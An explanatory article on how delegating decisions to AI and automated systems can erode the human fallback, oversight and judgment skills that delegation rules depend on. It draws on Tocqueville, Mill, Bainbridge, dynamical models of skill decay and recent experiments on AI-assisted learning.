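# How delegating decisions to automated systems affects, over time, the human skills it relies on

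## What human skills does a delegation rule depend on?

A delegation rule is a moral, professional or legal rule that says which decisions an automated system may make and what people must still do. Hospitals, airlines and government offices all use such rules. Most of them depend on someone being able to do the task by hand, check the result or take back the decision. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have argued that delegating the work can weaken those abilities. The evidence, from settings such as endoscopy clinics and airline cockpits, is uneven.

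Suppose a benefits office uses software to read each claim, settle the ones it classes as clear, and pass the doubtful ones to a caseworker, who decides them by hand. The caseworkers take over the whole queue if the software goes down, and managers can withdraw it if it starts making bad decisions. This kind of automation is not unusual. Norway, for example, pays child benefit to many parents without any caseworker deciding the case. The rule may well be a good one on the day the office adopts it, because the caseworkers were deciding every claim themselves until the week before.

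The rule most obviously depends on staff having fallback skill, the ability to do the task by hand when the system fails or the office withdraws it. They must then be able to process ordinary claims from start to finish by reading the evidence of income, applying the eligibility rules, and noticing which document is missing.

Reviewers also need oversight skill, the ability to tell a good output of the system from a bad one. A person's oversight skill can differ from their skill at doing the task. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, a theoretical paper on dividing work between people and AI, allows that delegation can reduce people's practice at a task while their competence at supervising it grows. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives the example of a physician who no longer does every calculation by hand but must still notice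 when a number is clinically implausible. A caseworker might likewise be slow at working out an award but quick to spot an absurd one. Oversight is harder at the benefits office because its reviewers see only the claims that the software marks as doubtful. They never see a claim that the software wrongly treats as clear unless somebody pulls a sample.

A delegation rule also depends on people's ability to decide whether to keep delegating at all. That decision falls to managers and ministers, and ultimately to voters. A caseworker could catch every wrong award and still have no view on whether the office has set the software the right goal. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper on how to hand tasks to AI systems, warns of a future in which the person in charge can delegate but cannot accurately judge the outcome (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). Yao argues that even if an AI carried out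 every specified task without error, somebody would still have to judge which purposes it should serve and whether the dependence on it is acceptable. If Yao is right, better software makes fallback skill less urgent but does not reduce the need for this judgment. The office must also be able to carry out a decision to withdraw the software, and Heydari notes that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill.

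Finally, the rule depends on conditions other than skills: training for new staff, records that let a caseworker reconstruct a decision, and appeals that bring mistakes to light. Yao observes that an appeal route is of little use to people who have never learned to use one. Skills alone are not enough either, because competent people cannot repair a system that gives them no role in it.

The European Union's AI Act also depends on human skills. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

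### Deskilling, never-skilling and complacency

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because the system does the work that used to teach it. In the benefits office, the veteran who used to decide forty kinds of claim and now hesitates over half of them is deskilled. Her colleague, who joined after the software arrived and has never decided a routine claim, is an example of never-skilling. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the second problem as a threat to the apprenticeship pipeline, because if junior work is automated, nobody gains the experience that senior judgment requires.

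Seniority does not always protect against never-skilling, though. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that a doctor with decades of practice is still close to a novice on an unfamiliar kind of case. If the AI supplies the diagnosis before the doctor has tried to reach one, the doctor may never form a mental pattern for that illness. The same could happen in the benefits office if the legislature creates a new benefit after the software is in place, because even veteran staff would have no earlier skill at it to fall back on.

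An unassisted test, which measures how people perform with the system switched off, may fail to distinguish people who have lost a skill from those who never had it, because both can do badly. Greengrass proposes looking at how fast they improve afterwards. Memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, even when they can no longer recall or recognise it. With practice, a deskilled clinician should therefore improve faster than one who never had the skill. This prediction still needs testing in clinics, but it matters for planning. Deskilled veterans may need a refresher course, whereas people who never learned the work need a full training programme and someone who still knows enough to teach it.

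Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right, and it can occur without any loss of skill. The paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, finds three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performs worse as a result. Lost ability is not among these elements. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as novices. It appeared when other tasks competed with monitoring for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

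A complacent caseworker still has the skill to judge claims, so she would pass an unassisted test that a deskilled one would fail, and a refresher course would probably do little for her. Each condition can contribute to the other. For example, a caseworker who approves claims without reading them gets no practice at judging them, so years of complacency could plausibly lead to deskilling.

### When a rule undermines itself

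A rule is self-undermining when following it gradually removes a condition it needs to work. The benefits office's rule would be self-undermining if deciding only doubtful claims for some years left caseworkers unable to run the office without the software or to tell when it was wrong.

Many delegation rules fail for reasons other than the loss of skill they cause. If the software misreads the income rules from its first day, or the office assigns reviews to temporary staff who have never decided a claim, the rule was bad from the start, and a careful inspection at launch could have found the fault. If the legislature rewrites the benefit and the software goes on applying the old law, an outside change has broken a rule that might otherwise have kept working. One way to tell whether the rule removed a missing skill is to ask whether the office would still have that skill if it had kept the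 same law, budget and people but gone on deciding claims by hand.

It is not always clear whether a delegation rule has undermined itself. An office might cut half its caseworkers because the software clears most of the queue. The remaining caseworkers still have their skills, but the rule has removed something it relies on, so it seems right to call this self-undermining too. A general hiring freeze with the same effect on the review team would be an outside event. Self-undermining is hard to catch early because an inspection on the first day will find every condition in place.

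Losing a skill undermines a delegation rule only if the rule still depends on that skill. Yao grants that most people no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables, and that a person can stop doing a routine calculation without losing any meaningful control over their affairs. If the benefits office kept a second, independent system in reserve, its staff could perhaps safely forget how to work out an award by hand, though somebody would still have to judge whether either system was getting the awards right. Some philosophers extend the worry to moral deskilling, in which people lose practised moral judgment because they have too few occasions to use it.

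### Tocqueville and Mill on unused faculties

In 1840 the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (Book Four, chapter VI), imagined a mild and attentive government that manages its citizens' affairs in detail but lets them elect it. The election is meant to safeguard them, since they still choose who controls their daily affairs. Tocqueville expected this safeguard to fail because choosing rulers well depends on habits that people form by running their own small affairs, and he thought they voted far too rarely to keep those habits alive. He could hardly conceive how people who had "entirely given up the habit of self-government" would choose their governors properly. A constitution of this kind, republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else, seemed to him "a short-lived monster" that would end either in freer institutions or in submission to a single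 master.

Tocqueville in effect described a delegation rule that undermines itself, because following it destroys people's ability to decide whether to keep delegating, and to whom. He had no measurements to support this. He thought elected guardians were much better than unelected ones, but that elections reduce the harm of centralised power without removing it.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill supplied the general premise in chapter III of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that the mental and moral powers, like the muscles, "are improved only by being used". He was criticizing obedience to custom, arguing that someone who does a thing because others do it makes no choice and so gets no practice in choosing. He also imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange living people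 for them. That remark concerns the worth of people in themselves, not whether a rule keeps working.

Chapter V of *On Liberty* describes a situation closer to the benefits office. Mill wanted citizens to do some public work, such as serving on juries and in local government, even where officials would do it better on average, because the work educates the citizens. When a bureaucracy absorbs all of a country's practical business, he argued, the public outside it becomes "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience, to criticise or check" what the officials do. This is an early statement of the loss of oversight skill. Mill saw that the loss would hurt the officials too, since only criticism from equally able outsiders could keep them from sinking into routine. His evidence was broad sketches of Russia, where the Czar could not govern against his own officials, and America, where any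 group of citizens could supposedly improvise a government. These sketches illustrate the claim more than they support it. He also declined to draw a fixed line between too much delegation and too little, calling it largely "a question of detail".

### Bainbridge's ironies

While Tocqueville and Mill wrote about whole publics, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the argument about trained operators and explained how the loss happens. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published in the engineering journal *Automatica*, dealt mainly with process plants, such as chemical works, and took some examples from the flight deck.

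She argues that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator away. They automate whatever they can work out how to automate, which removes the easy parts of the job. The operator keeps the hard parts, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill at the controls. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators changing a process from one level to another. Experienced operators make few movements and bring the output smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing and how hard to push. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore have become an inexperienced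 operator again. When the readings look strange, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his own last action.

Taking over also requires diagnosis, which depends on knowing how the process behaves. People build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises will therefore not replace the lost experience. Operators take over when something unusual is happening, so they need to be more skilled than average, but the automation has been removing the practice that would have given them that skill.

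The decline may stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to watch over an automated plant are former manual operators. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Deskilling comes first, as the veterans lose skills they no longer use, and never-skilling follows when they retire and their replacements have never learned those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and warns that people who learn a job with such tools may never acquire the knowledge needed to step in.

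Some of the ironies of automation that Bainbridge described do not come from skills fading over time. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She added that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors. A delegation rule that relies on such checking is bad from the start, even if the operators' skills are fresh. She also noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in suddenly lacks that feel, and Gan and Gan rightly distinguish an expert who has not followed the current situation from one whose competence has decayed.

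How much of this applies to office work is debatable. Bainbridge described a mechanism but did not estimate how quickly it works. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. A caseworker, unlike the operator of a plant in trouble, can usually stop to look up the regulation, and precise timing hardly matters in office work.

Caseworkers may lose working knowledge if software takes the simple claims and leaves them only the doubtful ones. Veterans may get more practice at difficult judgments than they ever had before, but Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, argues that people become expert at novel and borderline cases by engaging with simple ones. The amount of work that still reaches people also matters. Bainbridge accepted that operators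 who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience on the job, and a benefits office whose software refers a large and varied share of its claims might keep its caseworkers competent without special effort. As the software improves, fewer claims reach them. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

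## How can a rule that works at first undermine itself later?

Suppose the benefits office's software settles 30 per cent of claims in its first year and makes few mistakes. The managers compare its error rate with the caseworkers' and let it settle more kinds of claim. The caseworkers now decide fewer claims, get less practice and make slightly more mistakes. At the next review the software looks better by comparison, although nobody has improved it, so the managers let it settle still more kinds of claim.

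*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes this loop for individual users of AI as the "delegation feedback loop". As AI systems become cheaper, faster and more capable, people become more willing to delegate tasks. They then practise less, and abilities that need regular practice weaken, which gives them more reason to delegate. Systems analysts call a similar pattern "shifting the burden". Motivation may also drive the loop. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, argue that each time people delegate a task, working unaided feels harder afterwards. If so, people could start delegating more before their skills change.

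Studies support the separate steps, but *The Cognitive Divergence* acknowledges that nobody has tested the complete loop by following the same people over time. Describing the steps also doesn't show whether the loop stops after a small loss of skill or continues until none is left.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the loop with a pair of differential equations and work out where it can end. They consider one person doing a long series of similar tasks. Her skill, θ, is how well she would do a task alone on average, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level of someone with no practice. Her delegation, p, is the share of tasks she hands to an AI system, from 0 to 1. The system has a fixed skill, a, on the same scale as hers. Work at skill θ has a performance loss of (1 − θ)², so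 a caseworker with skill 0.7 has a loss of 0.09.

Her skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. She learns from her own mistakes, so she learns more when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates, p, and with her skill, θ. Δ sets the strength of forgetting. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end.

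Her delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

The bracket compares her performance loss with the system's. She delegates more when the system does better and takes work back when she does. κ sets how quickly she reacts. She responds only to how the two compare today.

The equations have two stable end states. In one, a person has full skill and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0). In the other, she has no skill left and delegates everything (θ = 0, p = 1). A person close to either state drifts into it.

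Between them lies one more point of balance. There she is exactly as skilled as the system, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and her learning exactly offsets her forgetting. Setting θ equal to a and solving for p gives

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

This balance is a saddle point. A few starting positions lead to it, but the slightest disturbance moves a person away from it in one direction or the other. More delegation slows her learning, and lower skill makes her delegate more, so a small departure grows.

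The starting positions that lead into the saddle form a curve, which is the boundary between the two outcomes. Someone who starts out delegating more than the boundary level for her skill ends with no skill, while someone who starts below it ends with full skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never falls as skill rises. A novice can therefore lose her skill at a level of delegation that an expert can sustain, although heavy enough delegation will leave even an expert with no skill.

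### Why a better system makes the low-skill end easier to reach

With a decay strength of 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. Raising the AI skill to 0.8 moves the saddle to a human skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.11.

If a caseworker with skill 0.7 hands a fifth of her claims to the software, her learning term is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and her forgetting term is 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28, so her skill slips a little at first whichever system she uses. If the software's skill is 0.5, its performance loss of 0.25 is much worse than her 0.09, so she takes claims back, her practice recovers, and she ends with full skill. If the software's skill is 0.8, its performance loss is only 0.04, so she hands over more claims, forgets faster, and eventually loses the skill altogether.

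Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI skill never moves the boundary up. As the AI skill approaches 1, the boundary drops towards zero delegation, and almost every starting position leads to the low-skill end. They also consider a system that improves while people are using it. The boundary then moves during a person's career, and someone who started on the safe side can end up on the other side. A supplier's upgrade could therefore make a sustainable delegation rule self-undermining, even if the office never changes the rule.

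The result depends on delegation responding to performance. If the office fixes the share of claims that go to the software, p, the second equation drops out and skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level. With p fixed at 0.3 and a decay strength Δ of 2, skill settles at 0.54. Under such a rule, an expert would lose considerable skill and a novice would gain some, but nobody's skill would fall to zero.

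Huang and Vishnoi plot a learner who starts with skill 0.4 and delegation 0.3, alongside a system of skill 0.5. If her delegation stayed fixed, her skill would climb to 0.54. If it adapts at the speed they use for their plots (κ = 3), she ends with no skill, because her starting delegation is above the boundary of about 0.24 for someone with skill 0.4. Her skill rises for a while before it falls, because she is still doing most of the tasks herself. Even an unassisted test would show her improving if given early enough.

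### Short-run gain, long-run loss

This learner benefits from the system at first. Her performance loss would be 0.36 if she worked alone, and delegating 30 per cent of her tasks lowers the average loss to about 0.33. But without the system, she would have gone on learning and would soon have overtaken it.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the system eventually performs worse with it than if she had never used it, and that her performance stays worse from then on. This begins no later than the moment when, working alone, she would have matched the system's skill. The disadvantage fades towards zero if she ends with full skill anyway, but it is permanent if she ends with low skill.

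A better system can postpone the reversal. A person who starts at skill 0.4 and works alone takes about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5. An office that reviewed its software after a year or two might therefore see only gains.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually reaches perfect skill, so that a patient human eventually outperforms any system with a skill below 1. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary benefit claims, but it poorly describes tasks at which AI already outperforms the best people. If human skill has a ceiling below the system's, the system does better at every level of human skill, and the high-skill end is no longer stable. Everyone who delegates at all then drifts towards full delegation. Their skill still disappears, but output does not get worse as long as the system works.

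### How much depends on the details

Huang and Vishnoi still found both end states when they varied their assumptions by changing how steeply the performance loss rises with error, adding random noise to people's reactions, or splitting skill into two parts that decay at different speeds. They established some of these results by algebra and others only by simulation.

In one variant, people also learn from the system's work. A person at the low-skill end then keeps some skill. If studying the system's outputs teaches her as strongly as disuse makes her forget, she settles at half the system's skill, or 0.4 for a system of skill 0.8. In another variant, the system's performance depends partly on the user's ability to direct it. This weakens the pull towards delegation, since a person who loses skill also gets less out of the system.

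People may misjudge the system too. In the model, overestimating its skill widens the range of starting positions that lead to the low-skill end. The benefits office could easily make this mistake because its caseworkers get the harder claims. Comparing overall error rates would make the software look better than it is, even if the caseworkers were better at every kind of claim.

When the system's quality varies from task to task, the equations keep the same form but use its average performance loss instead of a single skill level. This average hides differences that matter for oversight. A system that is slightly off on every claim can have the same average loss, and so the same effective skill of 0.8, as one that is perfect on 96 per cent of claims and completely wrong on the rest. The second system needs reviewers who can find the bad 4 per cent.

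### Does the loss still matter if the system is good?

In the low-skill end state, the system does all the work, so the final performance loss is the system's own, which is 0.25 when its skill is 0.5 and 0.04 when its skill is 0.8. As systems improve, more people reach this state, but each loses less output. With a near-perfect system the loss would be trivial, and someone who cares only about output could reasonably decide that the model describes a small problem.

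The skill is just as absent, though. If the office switches off a system of skill 0.8, the performance loss jumps from 0.04 to 1, the worst value the model allows. How much this matters depends on how often the system is unavailable and whether the outages come together. If it were unavailable for one claim in a hundred, the average performance loss would rise only to about 0.05. The average would be the same if the outages all fell within three or four consecutive days in a year, during which nobody could process any claims.

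*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two qualities that Huang and Vishnoi combine. Capability is how good a system's output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. Greater reliability reduces the need for fallback skill, but greater capability alone does not make failures rarer. A benefits office whose software decides claims very well but goes down every month still needs people who can decide them.

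The model has no separate variable for oversight skill, and its outside evaluator is assumed to score every output correctly. In the benefits office, the caseworkers are the evaluators. If judging an award takes the same practice as working one out, they will lose the ability to judge along with their other skills. Some of that ability could survive if supervision is a separate skill, as Heydari allows.

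Even with a perfect evaluator, people with low skill would have little reason to take the work back. Suppose a change in the law cuts the software's skill from 0.8 to 0.5. Its performance loss rises from 0.04 to 0.25, but an unpractised caseworker's loss is close to 1, so the office delegates as much as before. It is stuck with a mediocre system because its staff have become worse than the system.

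The loss in output need not shrink as systems improve. For the caseworker with skill 0.7, moving from a system of skill 0.5 to one of 0.8 raises her final performance loss from zero to 0.04, because with the weaker system she would have kept her skill and overtaken the stronger one. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar result from different assumptions. In its model, people choose how much effort to make, and effort builds skill. More assistance raises output at any given level of skill, but it also reduces effort, so over time there are fewer skilled people. Total output can end up lower than with less assistance, and the shortfall has no general upper limit.

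### Would foresight stop the loop?

The person in Huang and Vishnoi's model doesn't consider how delegating now will affect her skill later. An organisation that did consider this might avoid the problem.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, tested this with a decision-maker who fully anticipates the loss of skill. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, such a decision-maker can still rationally choose a path that ends in skill loss, because the earlier gains are worth it, so losing a skill doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Caosun and Aral reserve the word "trap" for cases in which AI leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than she would have been without it. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which applies their argument to whole organisations, this happens when the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the worker, as a manager who expects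 to move on in three years would, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker personally.

Foresight helps in some circumstances. Singh and colleagues model a firm that deliberately keeps workers involved, even though this lowers current output, because it may need them when the system fails. This can be most worthwhile when the system is moderately reliable, because workers learn best from a system that mostly works but occasionally fails. If it never failed, they would have nothing to stay ready for. Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings hold even when people look ahead. Planning can change how far the loop runs, but it does not guarantee that a well-run institution will keep its skills.

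### What the models have not established

Nobody has fitted Huang and Vishnoi's model to real people. They describe it as a guide to qualitative behaviour, and the one dataset they use to illustrate estimating its parameters is made up. Its unit of time has no fixed length in months or years. The figure of 0.11 for the saddle therefore comes from the equations with a decay strength of 2, and an office should not treat it as a safe limit on delegation.

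In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a separate model with the same two end states and a saddle between them, and added social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do. In their simulations, average human skill falls from 0.59 to 0.16 as AI capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level. They set the rate of forgetting using studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but each group had only one observed decline, so almost any curve would fit. For the pilots, they treated the share who failed a test as the average fall in skill. They acknowledge that current evidence does not support the threshold or the two end states, which follow from the equations they chose.

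Their most alarming claim, that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, comes from assuming that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly. Huang and Vishnoi's equations make a milder version of this assumption. If the office in their model withdraws the system completely, skill always recovers, but it takes about seven and a half times as long to reach 0.5 from 0.01 as from 0.4. Neither model distinguishes people who lost a skill from people who never learned it, so if Greengrass is right about relearning, both are too pessimistic about those who once had the skill.

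Other models allow different outcomes. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) assume that AI can strengthen human reasoning as well as weaken it, and find the conditions under which each happens. They call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

It is also uncertain whether people delegate because they see the system performing better. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative feelings about AI weakened. The rise is small and starts from a low level, but it looks more like habit than growing admiration for the system's results. Habit would keep delegation high even after the results got worse.

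Huang and Vishnoi specify two findings that would count against their mechanism. One is that early reliance on AI has no effect on later skill among people who started equally able. The other is that better AI does not lower the amount of delegation at which people begin to lose their skill. Researchers could test for both by varying people's access to AI and measuring their unassisted performance over many months.

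### Why nobody notices while the system works

An office normally judges a rule by its output, which is a poor guide to the skill behind it. *The Capability Transfer* notes that AI raises short-run productivity whether or not an organisation is heading for a trap, so the organisation cannot tell from productivity figures whether it is. It cannot tell from savings on wages either. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) cites a model by Bondi and Johnson in which standard productivity measures overstate AI's long-term benefit because they do not fully account for changes in workers' skills.

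Early results may be especially misleading. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, an essay on AI and productivity, argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent their careers learning what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the first operators of automated plants. If an office measures its software's benefits while such people are still on staff, it is partly measuring training that the software did not provide.

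Huang and Vishnoi point out that once a person delegates every task, her office can learn nothing about her own skill from her finished work. If she chooses some tasks to do alone, the results may still mislead, since she may have kept the ones she finds easy. To know her skill, the office has to give her randomly chosen tasks to do without the system.

Asking people how well they are doing is no substitute for measuring their performance. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a study of people who discussed misinformation with an AI, 27 per cent of participants belonged to a group who reported getting better at detecting it while their measured performance fell. These people did not know they were getting worse.

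### How this differs from policies that provoke their own repeal

Political scientists also study rules that undermine themselves, though usually in more visible ways. They call the general subject policy feedback, meaning how an existing policy changes the politics around it. *Policy Feedback* (Béland, Campbell and Weaver, 2022) distinguishes self-reinforcing feedback, which strengthens a policy's support, from self-undermining feedback, which weakens it. Most research has dealt with the self-reinforcing kind.

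The pensions that the United States paid to Union veterans after the Civil War had some effects that reinforced them and others that undermined them. The agency that ran them grew into one of the largest in the federal government, and a veterans' organisation lobbied to expand them. But the pensions also became entangled with party patronage, which eventually weakened support for them.

Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe how a policy can bring about its own replacement. It may impose unexpected losses on organised groups, who then fight it. Politicians may exploit voters' dislike of losses. Or new alternatives may emerge, so the existing policy is no longer the only practical choice. In each case, people can respond to the damage through politics and correct it.

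A delegation rule that erodes skills may produce none of this pressure. A family whose benefit stops by mistake will complain, but if caseworkers gradually lose the ability to decide claims, nobody is hurt until the office needs them to do it. The caseworkers might object, but they may not have noticed the change, and they may welcome a smaller workload. Deciding claims by hand also becomes less realistic every year, which leaves fewer alternatives.

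Politically, then, the rule can reinforce itself. According to Béland and colleagues, one way a policy can entrench itself is by changing what the state can do. An office that can no longer run without its software has a strong reason to keep it, so the loss of skill that makes the rule unsafe also makes it harder to repeal. A conspicuous failure could still turn the public against the software, but by then the office might have too few people who remember how to decide a claim.

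## Do people get worse at tasks they hand over to machines?

The models of the delegation loop assume that people lose skills they stop using, but don't give a rate in months or years. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss for more than a century, mostly without machines. They train people in a task, leave a gap without practice, and test them again.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they had lost an average of 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile of the original scores. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, so the skills used in office work may be especially vulnerable.

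*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) draws on far more data, pooling 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube.

| How researchers scored performance | Average loss per month without practice | Time until half the gain from training is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | about 6.5 months |
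| Speed | 0.06 standard deviations | about 13 months |
| A mixture of both | 0.06 standard deviations | about 11 months |

In his doctoral thesis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) estimates that someone who finishes training at the 90th percentile for accuracy drops to about the 61st after 9 to 12 months without using the skill. He also cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

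Results for individual tasks differ widely from these averages. Tatel found that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and there were signs that they kept complex skills better than simple ones. Even infrequent chances to perform a task slowed the loss of accuracy. People who hand over most of a task usually still do some of it, so a caseworker who decides only the doubtful claims should lose accuracy more slowly than one who has stopped deciding claims altogether.

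There is much less evidence about long gaps in practice. Nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's studies were shorter than a week, and only 14 were longer than a year. The studies also measure loss from the end of training, so their rates may not apply to someone with twenty years of practice. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that definitive answers about how much skill survives disuse "remain elusive". It is safe to expect some loss over months of complete disuse, but nobody can yet estimate a caseworker's rate of decline from these figures.

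### Failing to learn

In more recent experiments, researchers give people an AI system for a while, remove it, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. If the AI group does worse, its members may have failed to learn the skill, lost a skill they already had, or tried less hard. Discussions of these studies often don't distinguish between these three explanations.

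Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then sat an exam without help. During practice, one group had only its textbooks and notes, a second had a tool that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints instead of answers. Pupils with the ordinary tool scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the version that gave hints scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

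Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that most pupils with the ordinary tool simply asked it for the answer, and that its answers were right only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had given the guided tool the correct solutions and told it to offer hints, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the hints and how much from the better answers. The pupils with the ordinary tool were practising new material, so their low exam scores reflect a failure to learn rather than the loss of an old skill. They thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

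Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in working adults. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026), a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

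The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. People need this skill to check AI-written code, so the experiment bears on their ability to oversee AI as well as to work without it. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Within the AI group, the four engineers who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

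*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. The 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in a stage where two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal an object's position, and finally worked alone again. All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the group that had to give up a larger fraction for each reveal, and by 1.32 in the group that had to give up a smaller one.

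The difference between cheap help and no help could easily be due to chance (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). All the groups ended up equally accurate, although the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI. So cheap help at most made people learn more slowly. People who asked for help did worse afterwards than those who didn't, but they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

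### People who learn from the system

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in a randomly chosen half of the computer rooms. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without AI averaged 56 per cent, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, although this difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.068).

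Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. But a week later, nobody broke the rules, and the AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat better.

Their result is consistent with other research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many experiments in this field test tools adapted for teaching, which give learners less opportunity to hand over the work. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for example, 274 people practised mathematics. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, while those without help gained 1.85 per cent. Other studies find no effect on learning. *Toward Measuring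 AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

Instructions and incentives may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded them for high test scores. Shen and Tamkin told engineers to finish as fast as they could. A benefits office with a long queue of claims is more like the second experiment. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the exam in the Turkish school counted towards pupils' grades.

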